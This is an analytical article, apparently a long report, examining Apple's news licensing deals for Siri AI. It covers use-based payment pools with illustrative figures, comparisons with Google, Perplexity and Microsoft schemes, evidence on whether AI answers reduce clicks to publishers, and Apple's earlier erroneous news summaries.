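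Default blocking is still rare. Known Agents examined the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading English-language publishers and found that about 2%, or around 20 sites, refuse all bots by default. Many of those sites belong to News Corp. The pressure to block comes from bot traffic. Known Agents attributed about 34% of page views over 90 days to bots across a random sample of more than 5,000 websites, which was not limited to news.

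Blocking can also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit access by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves copies of web pages, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted by Techdirt. Major publishers that restricted the archive earlier feared that AI companies would take articles from its collection. Karl Bode objected in Techdirt that such blocks damage the historical record. The Guardian and USA Today Co. restricted the archive and later signed with Apple, another sign that publishers can oppose unpaid copying while selling access.

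### Local outlets and Apple's choice of partners

Apple's list favours large organisations, but some of them include local newsrooms. USA Today Co. said its deal covers journalism from more than 200 newsrooms across the United States. Siri AI can therefore draw on licensed reporting about a school board in Arizona or a council vote in Tennessee if one of the company's papers covered it.

An independent paper benefits only if Apple offers it a deal. Negotiating a contract takes lawyers and time on both sides, and Apple gets far more reporting from an agreement with a chain than from one with a small newsroom. Apple promised to add regional publishers but did not say how it would choose them or whether a paper with a handful of reporters could apply.

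A small outlet with a contract might still earn little. Thesis9 argued that a pool based on use could favour large general-news brands over smaller or specialist titles. A town newspaper may be the only source for a planning decision, but perhaps just a few dozen people will ask about it. If Apple counts answers and pays nothing extra for being the only source, the paper would earn less from that story than a national outlet earns from a report that many others also published.

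Outlets without an announced deal can appear in answers too. When Scire asked Siri AI for news around Boston on the day of the announcement, it linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and two local television stations, none of which Apple had named as partners. Any of the three may have an unannounced contract. If they don't, Siri AI is citing them without Apple owing them anything.

Bay City News, a local news organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area that asks its readers for donations, has complained that AI bots take its journalism and repurpose it without giving credit (Nakashima, 2026, *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*). The outlet eventually found a way to block them. The complaint is about AI bots in general, and Apple says that its own crawler obeys robots.txt, but it shows that a small publisher can lose credit as well as money. People who never see where a story came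 from have no reason to donate to the newsroom that reported it.

Small publishers may do better by negotiating together. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, runs an AI licensing programme for its members and publicised Apple's deals in *Apple Announces Partnership with News Organizations to Expand access to News Content* (2026). The SPUR Coalition, which major news organisations formed in 2026, is working on technical standards for licensing and protecting content. Common standards could save a small newsroom some of the cost of building its own system, though the newsroom would still need a buyer for its content.

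Apple's choice of partners also affects which political viewpoints Siri AI can draw on. Its American partners include Newsmax, a conservative television channel, as well as CNN and The Washington Post. In Britain, Apple signed the left-leaning Guardian and the right-leaning Telegraph. AP and the BBC presented their neutrality as a reason to use their work.

A broad list of partners doesn't guarantee a balanced answer, because the system may use only two or three articles for any one question. Someone who asks about a tax bill could get an answer based mainly on Newsmax or mainly on The Guardian, with the facts that outlet chose to stress. To judge the balance, an outside researcher would need to know which sources Siri AI uses for many disputed questions, not just which publishers are Apple's partners.

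### The four points of disagreement

Apple's case and the case for holding back conflict on four points:

- Whether payment by use is enough. AP wants "fair compensation", while a publisher that waits may hope for a guaranteed fee or a higher price.
- Whether links bring readers back. Apple presents them as an easy way to reach the publisher's own site, but Evans sees human traffic shrinking as bot traffic grows.
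- Whether licensed news makes answers more accurate. Apple and its partners say that it does, although a model can still misread a good article.
- Whether Apple needs permission. Dow Jones wants companies to negotiate before they use its work, whereas Apple's rules let it answer from free pages unless the publisher opts out.

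## Whether payment by use pays publishers enough

Nobody has published what any partner earns from Siri AI. A publisher's income depends on the size of Apple's payment pool and on how much of the assistant's news comes from that publisher. If the pool is about $100 million, the smallest sum consistent with Bruell's August report, most partners would earn far less than the largest AI deals pay. If it is closer to $1 billion a year, some could earn about as much as the New York Times gets from Amazon.

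### Three contracts

Apple could pay a guaranteed fee, a fixed rate for each use, or a share of a fixed pool. To compare these options, suppose that in one year Siri AI uses one publisher's articles *u* times and all partners' articles *U* times.

Under a guaranteed fee, Apple pays an agreed sum regardless of *u*. Apple risks overpaying if few people ask questions the articles can answer, and the publisher risks selling its articles too cheaply if they prove popular.

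Under a fixed rate, Apple pays an agreed price *r* for each use, so a publisher whose articles are used *u* times earns *r* × *u*. The publisher earns little if Siri AI seldom uses its articles. Apple pays *r* × *U* in total, where *U* is the number of uses across all publishers. This total has no upper limit, so Apple bears the risk that people ask far more news questions than it expected.

Under a fixed pool, Apple sets aside a sum and divides it among publishers according to their share of all uses. Apple knows its bill in advance, but a publisher's income can fall even if Siri AI uses its articles as often as before, because the assistant may use other partners' articles more. The pool also protects publishers if the assistant proves unpopular. If use of every publisher's articles falls by the same proportion, each publisher earns the same amount as before, because Apple still pays out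 the full sum.

Bruell's August report is consistent with either a fixed rate or a pool, but The Information's sources described a pool in November. Nothing published ties that pool to Apple's revenue, although the phrase "revenue pool" in the November headline could suggest that publishers get a percentage of what Apple earns from the assistant. A percentage would grow with that revenue, while a fixed pool would grow only if Apple chose to enlarge it or a contract required Apple to do so.

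Apple could also pay a fixed rate per use until its payments reached a limit, which neither account rules out. This would be worse for publishers than either a rate with no limit or a fixed pool. Apple would keep the unspent part of its budget if few people asked about the news, and the limit would lower the average payment per use if many did.

### An illustrative pool

Apple has disclosed neither the size of the pool nor the number of uses, so these figures are illustrative. If the pool were $100 million a year and Siri AI used partners' articles one billion times that year, each use would earn 10 cents. A publisher with 20 million uses, or 2% of the total, would earn $2 million, the same as it would get from an even split among 50 partners.

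The table shows how that publisher's yearly income changes with the assistant's popularity or the list of partners. One column spreads the same $100 million over three years, because the period it covers is unknown.

| Illustrative case | $100 million pool each year | $100 million pool over three years | Fixed rate of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billion uses, 2% of them the publisher's | $2 million | $667,000 | $2 million |
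| All uses double | $2 million | $667,000 | $4 million |
| All uses halve | $2 million | $667,000 | $1 million |
| New partners add uses and end up with a quarter of the total | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $2 million |

If all uses double, Siri AI draws on the publisher's articles 40 million times instead of 20 million. The publisher's share of the total is still 2%, so it earns the same $2 million from the annual pool, and each use now pays 5 cents instead of 10. At a fixed 10-cent rate, it would earn $4 million. Under a pool, Apple keeps the extra $2 million that the publisher would have earned from the assistant's growth.

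When new partners account for a quarter of all uses, the publisher's share falls from 2% to 1.5% and its income from the annual pool falls to $1.5 million, although the assistant uses its articles as often as before. A fixed rate per use would prevent this loss, but only because the new partners' uses add to the existing ones. If Siri AI instead replaced a quarter of the existing partners' uses with uses of the new partners' articles, the publisher would have 15 million uses and earn $1.5 million under either the pool or the fixed rate.

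Apple has said it will add publishers, so existing partners' shares of the pool will probably shrink. To keep this publisher's income at $2 million, Apple would have to raise the pool by a third, to about $133 million. It is not known whether the contracts require such an increase.

The publisher's income from a pool depends on the size of the pool and the publisher's share of it, so the assumed total of one billion uses does not affect it. Each use would be worth $1 if there were 100 million uses in total and one cent if there were ten billion, but 2% of the pool would be $2 million in both cases. A high price per use can therefore mislead a publisher that is considering a pool.

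If the pool is the nine-figure budget from August, it could also be much larger than $100 million. The same 2% would bring in $18 million a year from a pool of $900 million a year, but about $667,000 a year from $100 million spread over three years. Both amounts are nine-figure budgets, yet the first payment is 27 times the second, so it's impossible to tell from the reports whether Apple's offer is generous.

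### Prices of other AI deals

Two guaranteed-fee deals have widely reported prices. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is potentially worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. Amazon agreed to pay the New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year, according to a 2025 Engadget report cited by The Next Web.

To earn the same amounts from the illustrative pool, a publisher would need these shares of all uses:

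| Yearly income to match | Share of a $100 million annual pool | Share of $100 million over three years |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million, the low end of Amazon's fee | 20% | 60% |
| $25 million, the high end of Amazon's fee | 25% | 75% |
| $50 million, News Corp's average from OpenAI | 50% | More than the whole pool |

No more than five publishers could have a 20% share at once, and Apple has more than 20 partners. If the pool is near the bottom of the nine-figure range, at most a few partners can earn as much as the Times gets from Amazon. Under the three-year version, News Corp's annual average would exceed Apple's total annual payments to its partners.

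The Next Web called both deals "floors", meaning the buyer owes the money whether or not anyone reads the content. The evidence doesn't show this for News Corp, because a deal "potentially" worth $250 million may include payments that depend on conditions. News Corp also owns newspapers in several countries, so its price is a poor guide to what a single newspaper could ask.

The deals also cover different rights. News Corp said in May 2024 that its agreement lets OpenAI show content from News Corp titles in answers to users' questions and use it to improve OpenAI's products. The licence covers current and archived articles. The Times's agreement with Amazon, announced in May 2025, lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its Alexa assistant, and train its own AI models on Times content.

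If Apple's contracts exclude training, Apple is buying less than Amazon did and should pay less, and the publishers can sell the training rights to someone else. Neither Amazon nor the Times has said how much of the fee is for training, so nobody can work out how much of the price difference comes from the difference in rights.

Most publishers could not get a fee like the Times's. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, described a guide from Prebid, an organisation that develops open-source advertising software. According to the guide, direct deals can be worth up to $50 million a year, but they go mostly to the largest groups. At the low end, an AI company might pay a tenth of a cent per page. At that price, a publisher would earn $20,000 from 20 million pages, one hundredth of what 20 million uses earn in the illustrative pool.

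An AI company could buy a page once and answer many questions from it, so a page and a use are different units. Still, the range explains why publishers of different sizes might judge the same Apple contract differently. Two million dollars would disappoint a company with News Corp's options, but it could be the largest AI payment available to a publisher that nobody has offered a direct deal.

### The risk of paying for unused articles

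Apple objects to a guaranteed fee because it might pay for content nobody asks for. Suppose it owed a publisher $20 million a year and Siri AI used the publisher's articles 20 million times that year. Each use would cost $1, ten times the price in the illustrative pool. If Siri AI used the articles only two million times, each use would cost $10. Guaranteeing $20 million a year to each of the 21 partners Apple named would cost $420 million a year, however little Siri AI used their articles.

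Publishers can reply that Apple benefits from having the reporting available, even when nobody asks about it. A newspaper pays its court reporter to attend a trial months before anyone asks Siri AI about the verdict, and it pays for many hearings that no user will ever mention. An assistant meant to answer questions on almost any subject depends on someone covering those subjects in advance. Under payment by use, the newspaper earns nothing from Apple for that work until a user asks about it, and perhaps very little then.

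Both arguments have some force, and together they support a contract with a modest guaranteed fee for access and a further payment for use. Some publishers accept either a lump sum or payment by use. People Inc. has sold articles both ways, as Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* reported in November 2025. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, described the company's lump-sum deal with OpenAI as "all you can eat" and its pay-per-use deal with Microsoft as "a la carte". "We are very happy with either model," he said, provided that AI companies respect the content and pay for it.

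### What similar schemes have paid

Several other companies have tried payment by use, but few of them have disclosed what publishers earn.

Apple News+ is a precedent for paying publishers by use. Before the service launched in 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple planned to keep about half of the subscription revenue and divide the rest among publishers by the time readers spent on their articles. This is also a pool, but it grows with the number of subscribers. The arrangements have brought meaningful revenue to several news and magazine companies, while others have left, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Discusses Paying Publishers to Improve Siri*.

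People Inc.'s results give a rough idea of how much licensing can bring in. Its licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026). That total combines payments from Apple News, AI companies and other partners, and does not show how much each paid. Licensing made up about 18% of the company's digital revenue, which rose 2% even though digital advertising fell 8%.

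The quarter ended on 30 September, about two weeks after Apple released Siri AI to the public, so it probably included little or no income from the assistant. If People Inc. earned $2 million a year from Siri AI, as in the illustrative example, that would be $500,000 a quarter, or about 1% of its licensing revenue, which would help only slightly. Even though licensing revenue grew quickly, revenue for the whole publishing business fell 5% because print declined sharply, and the company is cutting 195 jobs.

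Google's pilot programme provides the most informative payment figures so far. Rijo (2026) reported in September, in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, that Google pays about 100 publishers for contributions to its AI answers. Small and midsize sites receive payments equal to less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, so a site that earns $2 million from advertising would get under $2,000. One early participant receives more than $1 million a year.

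*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported that Google had been quietly expanding the scheme and that some critics were sceptical. The scheme's payments show that a formula based on use or value can leave most participants with almost nothing while one or two do well, which is a risk for Apple's smaller partners. The amounts may not carry over to Apple's deals, because Apple may pay more generously and the publishers it has named are mostly larger than the sites at the bottom of Google's range.

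In August 2025, the AI search company Perplexity announced a scheme that resembles the reported Apple pool. It set aside $42.5 million for publishers and promised them 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a new subscription linked to its web browser, Comet, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works* said the shared revenue also included money from Perplexity's more expensive Pro and Max subscriptions. The difference matters to publishers because Comet Plus cost only $5.

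Perplexity counts three kinds of use: a visit to the publisher's site through Comet, a citation in an answer, and a task for which Comet's AI assistant uses the publisher's content. Jessica Chan, who leads its publisher partnerships, did not explain publicly how much each kind is worth, and said the details would be specific to the partners. Chan thought publishers could make "millions", but that depended on how many people used Comet, which Perplexity declined to share.

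There is little other evidence of payments from Perplexity. For *Here are the hurdles to Perplexity's pitch as the publisher-friendly LLM*, Digiday asked eight participants in the company's publisher programme about their revenue. Five declined to answer, two did not reply in time, and the article gave no figure from the eighth. That programme, which began before Comet Plus, shared advertising revenue, and Chan acknowledged that the sum was "not a humongous number yet". According to Sacra's analysis *Perplexity Targets Prosumer Work Against Claude*, Perplexity dropped advertising in February 2026. If so, the older programme has no new advertising revenue to share.

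Apple starts with a big advantage over Perplexity because it can put Siri AI on phones that people already own, so its publishers don't have to wait for users to choose a new browser. But if Apple's payment pool is fixed, its publishers stand to gain less from the product's success. Perplexity promised publishers a percentage of subscription revenue, and nobody has reported a similar promise from Apple.

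Microsoft takes a different approach with its Publisher Content Marketplace, where AI companies can license articles from many publishers. In *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), Microsoft promised to pay publishers "on delivered value", to let them set licensing terms and to report how AI products use their work. It named seven publishers that helped design the system. Five of them, AP, Condé Nast, Hearst, People Inc. and USA Today Co., are also on Apple's list, so they can compare the two offers.

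Microsoft vice-president Nikhil Kolar said in Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its 'click-to-sign' publisher AI content marketplace* that an AI company might pay much more for a particular source that a user needs for an important decision than for a match score, which many sources can supply. Microsoft was still experimenting with prices and had negotiated each pilot contract separately, although it wanted a standard contract that publishers could accept with a click. It has not published its rates or any publisher's earnings.

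Cloudflare has a Pay Per Use scheme separate from its pay-per-crawl system, which charges AI companies for visiting a page. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare And Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) shows that the companies' schemes differ in how they compensate publishers, how much control site owners have, and what they report. Publishers comparing Apple's offer with these schemes need to know those terms as well as the price.

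### What Apple counts

Apple could count a use at any of several points, from when Siri retrieves an article to when a reader taps the link to it. Its choice can move millions of dollars between publishers without changing the total Apple spends.

Suppose a news agency supplies 4% of the articles the model receives but gets only 1% of the links in its answers, because many links go to newspapers that carry the agency's reports. A magazine supplies 1% of the articles and gets 3% of the links. If Apple divides $100 million among publishers according to the articles they supply, the agency earns $4 million and the magazine $1 million. If Apple divides it according to links, the agency earns $1 million and the magazine $3 million.

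An early test of Siri AI shows how hard such cases could be. On the day Apple announced the deals, Scire asked for the day's top news, and one of the two links went to Yahoo News's copy of an article by USA Today Co., which is a partner. A contract that pays by the link would have to specify which company gets the money. Siri AI gave no links for what it identified as the weekend's three biggest stories, so such a contract would have paid publishers nothing for them. Apple may not have begun using licensed articles by then, and it may count use in a way that the answers don't show.

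The definition also determines whether unlicensed sites reduce the partners' income. In the illustrative example, *U* counts only uses of partners' articles, so the partners receive the whole $100 million. Apple could instead count uses of every web source in Siri AI's answers. If half of those uses came from sites without a deal, the publisher with 2% of partner uses would have 1% of all uses. It would earn $1 million, and Apple would keep $50 million of the pool.

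This choice affects which articles Apple has reason to use. At a fixed rate, Apple saves 10 cents whenever Siri AI answers from a free site without a contract. Apple also saves money this way if it pays from a pool that counts unlicensed uses, because each one leaves Apple with more of the money. If the pool counts only partners' uses, an extra use of a licensed article costs Apple nothing, so it has no financial reason to avoid one. What goes into the total therefore matters to publishers as much as what counts as one of their own uses.

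Apple could also give some uses more weight than others, as Microsoft's idea of value implies. At 10 cents per use, a town newspaper that broke a story about contaminated water and earned 100,000 uses from it would receive $10,000. If Apple gave five times the weight to reporting that no other outlet had, the newspaper would receive close to $50,000, and the other publishers in the pool would receive slightly less. Deciding what counts as exclusive would be difficult, because other outlets may repeat the story within minutes.

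### Minimum payments

A minimum payment would shift some of the risk back to Apple. The proposal Bruell described in August had no minimum, according to The Next Web, but Apple may have added one to some or all of the contracts it later signed.

One version is an advance, where Apple could pay a publisher $1.5 million at the start of the year and count it against whatever the articles later earn. If they earned $2 million, Apple would owe another $500,000. If they earned only $400,000, the publisher would still keep the $1.5 million. This especially helps a newsroom that has to plan salaries before it knows how many questions people will ask.

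A guaranteed minimum helps partners as a group only if Apple adds money to pay for it. Paying 21 publishers $1.5 million each would take $31.5 million. If that came out of a $100 million pool, $68.5 million would remain to divide by use. Publishers whose work is used often would then be paying for the minimum given to those whose work is used little, and Apple would spend no more than before.

A minimum rate per use protects publishers against dilution instead. Suppose the contracts set it at 8 cents and total uses double to two billion. A publisher with 40 million uses would earn $3.2 million, compared with $2 million from an ordinary pool, and Apple would have to raise its spending to $160 million. Apple has less reason to accept a minimum rate than an advance, because a pool appeals to Apple by fixing its total cost, and a minimum rate would remove that certainty.

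Large publishers have a better chance of negotiating either kind of minimum. A national news agency can threaten to withhold reporting that Apple needs every day for Siri AI, but Apple can launch Siri AI in most places without any one town's newspaper. The publishers that get a minimum may therefore be those that could best survive a year of low payments by use.

### Checking the count

What publishers earn also depends on an accurate count of uses. In August, The Next Web wrote that payment by use is "only auditable if the publisher can see the count." If the payments come from a shared pool, a publisher can't check its payment from its own count alone, because the amount also depends on other publishers' uses.

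In the illustrative pool, if Apple failed to count one in ten of the publisher's 20 million uses, the publisher would lose almost $200,000 a year. The publisher might notice this error if it kept its own records of how often Siri AI cited it. If Apple counted the publisher's uses correctly but overstated every other partner's by 10%, the publisher would lose about $180,000 and could not detect the error from its own records.

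A right to audit would deal with both cases. Publishers may not want to show their figures to competitors, so the contracts could let an independent auditor inspect all the counts and confirm each partner's share. The auditor would also have to check that Apple applied the definition of a use consistently, including to articles that appear on several sites. Because Apple promises not to store users' questions on its servers, the auditor could not review past answers. It could instead run test questions and compare the results with Apple's totals.

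PYMNTS suggested that Apple's model could help publishers see more clearly how often an AI service relies on their work. A publisher that knew its share of Siri AI's news answers could use the figure in negotiations with other companies. But publishers would get this information only if Apple shared its records, and it could pay them by use without doing so.

Apple's rivals have used this question to promote their own schemes. Chan said that publishers on platforms such as Apple News may have "little visibility into how revenue is actually split", and presented Perplexity's model as an improvement. Publishing executives who spoke to Digiday had similar doubts about how Perplexity would divide its pool. Microsoft says its marketplace includes usage reports, but someone independent still needs to check reports produced by the buyer or marketplace.

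Publishers are also trying to set their own rules for counting. The SPUR Coalition hopes its Content Telemetry Framework will replace opaque copying with licences based on use that publishers can see and control. If Apple adopted a common standard like this, its partners could compare uses in Siri AI with uses elsewhere. They would still need an agreed price and access to Apple's totals to check that they had been paid correctly.

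## Whether links in the answers bring readers back

Apple says the links in Siri AI's answers let people "explore topics in more depth, directly on the publisher's platform". A publisher gets any such visits on top of whatever Apple pays, but it may lose visits it used to get from search if most people read only the answer. Apple has not published figures on how often people tap the links, so the evidence comes from one journalist's trial of Siri AI and from much larger studies of Google.

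### A trial on the day of the announcement

On 30 November, Scire asked Siri AI for news of the day, the weekend and the Boston area. Scire thought the answers were reasonably good but was much less impressed by the links.

All three links in the Boston answer went to homepages. GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) explained that this is a problem because the lead story may change within hours, and even if the right article is still there, the reader has to work out which headline matches the sentence in the answer.

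For Monday's top news, Siri AI listed five stories: the end of hurricane season, Amazon's re:Invent conference, the collapse of Israel's coalition talks, a White House comment on Nvidia chip exports, and a reported plan by Kim Jong Un to visit China. It gave two links for the five stories. One led to a USA Today Co. article on Yahoo News, so a reader who tapped it would land on Yahoo's site. The other led to a DailyAI roundup. Two links could be enough, because one article can support several facts, but readers would need to know which facts each link supports.

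The weekend answer was worse. Siri AI named the seizure of United Fidelity Bank, Iranian threats to American data centres and Spain's political shift to the right as the three biggest stories, but neither of its two links was about any of them. One led to an item on The Profiler, a South African news site, about South Africa taking over the presidency of a United Nations conference. The other led to a press release about an index of supply chain activity.

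Siri AI gave Scire seven links in total, and none led to the site of a publisher that Apple had named as a partner. The closest was the link to the Yahoo copy.

That result counts against Apple's claim, but three questions from one person on one day can't show how often such answers occur. Most partners' articles may not have been in use yet. The Associated Press said that day that its news was "now available" through Siri AI, but the other start dates are mostly unknown. AP's reporting may have gone into the answers without a link, or Siri AI may not have used it. The trial also shows only which links people could tap, not how many people would tap them. No larger public test of Siri AI's news links seems to have appeared since.

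### Clicks when Google shows a summary

Google's AI Overviews are the closest thing to Siri AI's answers that researchers have studied at scale. These summaries appear on many search pages, usually above the ordinary results, and link to some of their sources. Google made them a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from March 2025 for 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of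 visits to pages without one.

These figures alone don't prove that the summaries caused the difference. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search (60% of those that begin with a word such as "who" or "why", for example), and people who want a quick fact may click less anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same records with a statistical model that allowed for the wording and length of each search and for each person's habits. The gap remained, but the paper does not claim to show that the summaries caused it.

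A randomised experiment gives better evidence. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For another, it removed the AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of these two groups either noticed no change or were unsure.

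On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews the extension hid. The overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38%. The share of searches that led to no outside site was 72% with overviews and 54% without. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups behaved similarly, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

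The 0.38 includes clicks on the overview's own links, so those links did not make up for the clicks the other results lost. In an article about a revised version of the paper, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8% and wrote that links inside overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks. In the experiment, people who clicked spent about as long on the site, and were about as likely to leave at once, whether or not Google had shown them an overview. The experiment therefore found no sign of the better visits that Google has said overviews send to websites.

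*AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026), a study by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, gives a higher figure. Law compared 150,000 search terms that triggered an overview in December 2025 with 150,000 that did not. For the terms with overviews, the top result's click rate on desktop computers fell from 7.3% in December 2023, before the overviews, to 1.6% two years later. The rate for the other terms also fell, from 7.6% to 3.9%. Law assumed that without overviews, the first group's rate would have fallen by the same proportion, to 3.7%. The actual rate of 1.6% was 58% lower than that.

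The 58% figure applies to the top result on searches that show an overview, so it is not the share of a publisher's traffic that Google's summaries have taken. The gap for the tenth result was only 19%. The 58% figure also depends on the two groups of search terms being similar enough for one to predict the other.

Studies of whole websites find smaller losses. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. Readers of those versions lived mostly where Google did not yet show overviews by default. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the German and French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The loss is smaller than in the experiment partly because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States,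 and Google showed overviews on only some searches.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that a survey by the trade group Digital Content Next found a median fall of 10% in visits from Google to news and magazine publishers over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. A year-on-year fall can have causes other than AI summaries, such as a quieter news year. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", according to Digiday. But total traffic can stay fairly steady even if clicks drop sharply on the searches that show a summary.

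### From a search page to an assistant

A Google page with an overview still lists ordinary results, which get most of the clicks. Scire mentioned source links in Siri AI's answers but no ordinary results. Someone who would have chosen an ordinary result on Google might tap a source link instead, or might not tap any link.

The best clue comes from a third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, whose searches the extension sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In AI Mode, as in Siri AI, people can ask a follow-up question instead of opening an article. This group made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches by people using ordinary Google with its overviews. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it,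 and those who stayed may have been unusually fond of AI. Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

AI Mode shows its links on a screen, but none of these studies covers spoken answers. Someone who hears an answer in the car could open the article on a Mac that evening, because Apple gathers conversations from all of a user's devices in one place, but nobody has published how many people do this.

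Screen size also matters, because a phone may show none of an overview's sources until the user taps "Show more", as Chapekis and colleagues noted. Agarwal and Sen's experiment and Law's study covered only desktop computers, so their click rates may be higher than those for an assistant that people use mainly on iPhones.

However, these studies cover searches of every kind, and only about 5% of the AI summaries in Pew's study linked to a news site. News may hold people's interest better than most subjects, so news answers might lead to more taps than these averages suggest, provided that the links go to the right articles. Someone who asks when the polls close needs one fact, but a customer who hears that regulators have seized their bank will probably want the full report. In Scire's trial, the bank's customers would have found no link.

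### Lost visits and new ones

Apple could reply that many people who ask Siri AI about the news would never have visited a publisher anyway. This is plausible, since more than half of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment led to no outside site even without an overview. Across all American Google searches in early 2026, the figure was 68%, according to a SparkToro analysis reported by UCLA Anderson Review. A driver who asks Siri AI about the bank might otherwise have waited for the radio news, so the publisher gains a visit if the driver later taps a link.

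News aggregators, which collect headlines from many publishers, are a precedent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that mostly found aggregators brought publishers more readers, although publishers had accused them of taking readers away. Spanish publishers, for example, lost traffic when Google News was unavailable in Spain. The comparison is limited because an aggregator mainly sends people to articles, whereas an assistant can tell them enough that they don't need the article. Agarwal and Sen also found that people searched about as often with overviews as without, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. People could ask a voice assistant more questions, since they can use it when typing is awkward.

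The loss also depends on what people would have used instead of Siri AI. Publishers may lose many visits when an AI answer replaces a plain page of links. They have fewer visits left to lose when someone switches from today's Google, because Google's own summaries have already reduced them.

Counting taps on links wouldn't show whether Siri AI brings a newspaper more visits overall. A newspaper that received 10,000 visits a month from Siri AI might have lost 30,000 from search over the same period, or none. To measure the net effect, Apple could run an experiment with volunteers. Siri AI would answer news questions with a plain list of links for some of them, chosen at random, and write answers as usual for the rest. The researchers would count every visit each group made to news sites, including visits through search, bookmarks and the publishers' apps. If the group with written answers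 made fewer visits, the answers would be replacing visits.

Publishers could try a rougher comparison without Apple's help. Siri AI doesn't work on iPhones in Ireland, because Ireland is in the EU, but that restriction doesn't apply in Britain. The Guardian could compare visits from iPhones in the two countries before and after Apple released the assistant on 14 September, much as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared language editions of Wikipedia. A fall in Britain relative to Ireland would suggest that Siri AI had reduced visits. The effect may be too small to detect, because many iPhones can't run Siri AI, and a big British news story could hide it.

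### The payment that would make up for a lost visit

To break even, a publisher needs a payment per answer equal to the value of a visit multiplied by the number of visits lost per answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a visit earns the publisher 5 cents from advertising. If the publisher loses 0.23 visits per answer, the drop in clicks per search in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, it needs 1.15 cents per answer.

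Visits can also lead to subscriptions. If one visit in 500 produced a subscription worth $100 to the publisher, the average value of a visit would rise by 20 cents to 25 cents, and the break-even payment would rise to 5.75 cents.

| Visits lost per answer | Break-even payment if a visit is worth 5 cents | Break-even payment if a visit is worth 25 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
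| 0.23 | 1.15 cents | 5.75 cents |
| One | 5 cents | 25 cents |

The illustrative $100 million pool pays 10 cents per use. If each answer counted as one use, that would cover the publisher's loss in every case in the table except the last, where each answer replaces a visit worth 25 cents.

If the pool is fixed, the deal gets worse for publishers as the assistant becomes more popular, because the payment per answer falls while each lost visit costs them as much as before. A $100 million pool would cover a loss of 5.75 cents per answer up to about 1.7 billion answers a year, or a loss of 1.15 cents up to about 8.7 billion. Publishers could therefore gain money in the first year and lose it a few years later.

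The payment may also go to a publisher other than the one that lost the visit. The 0.23 clicks lost in the experiment are a total for all websites. Siri AI might answer from a CNN report when the user would otherwise have opened The Boston Globe. CNN would then earn a payment without losing a visit, while the Globe would lose a visit and, if it has no contract, receive nothing. A partner can therefore profit from Siri AI even if news sites as a whole lose.

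Agarwal and Sen doubt that payment per citation would be enough for publishers that need visits to build a relationship with their readers. They argue that a licence can replace some advertising income, but it doesn't help a newspaper learn what its audience likes or turn occasional readers into subscribers. Even AP, which depends less on visits, could suffer indirectly, because many of its customers are newspapers that can't keep paying for its reports without readers on their sites.

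## Whether licensed news makes the answers more accurate

Apple says its partnerships help Siri AI give answers that are "even more timely and accurate". In the announcement, Apple gave no error rate with or without the partners' articles, and no outside test seems to have measured the difference. A licence could help when the assistant would otherwise lack the right article, but it helps much less when the assistant has the article and misreports it, as Apple's own news summaries did in 2024.

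### The false alerts of 2024 and 2025

The summaries were a feature of iOS 18 that condensed several notifications from one app into a line or two. In November 2024, a summary of New York Times alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In December, a summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, then charged with killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself, though the BBC had never reported this.

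The BBC complained to Apple, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on the company to withdraw the feature. In early January 2025, before the final of the world darts championship had been played, another summary of a BBC alert identified Luke Littler as the winner. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly. On 16 January it switched them off for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, which it released to the public later that month.

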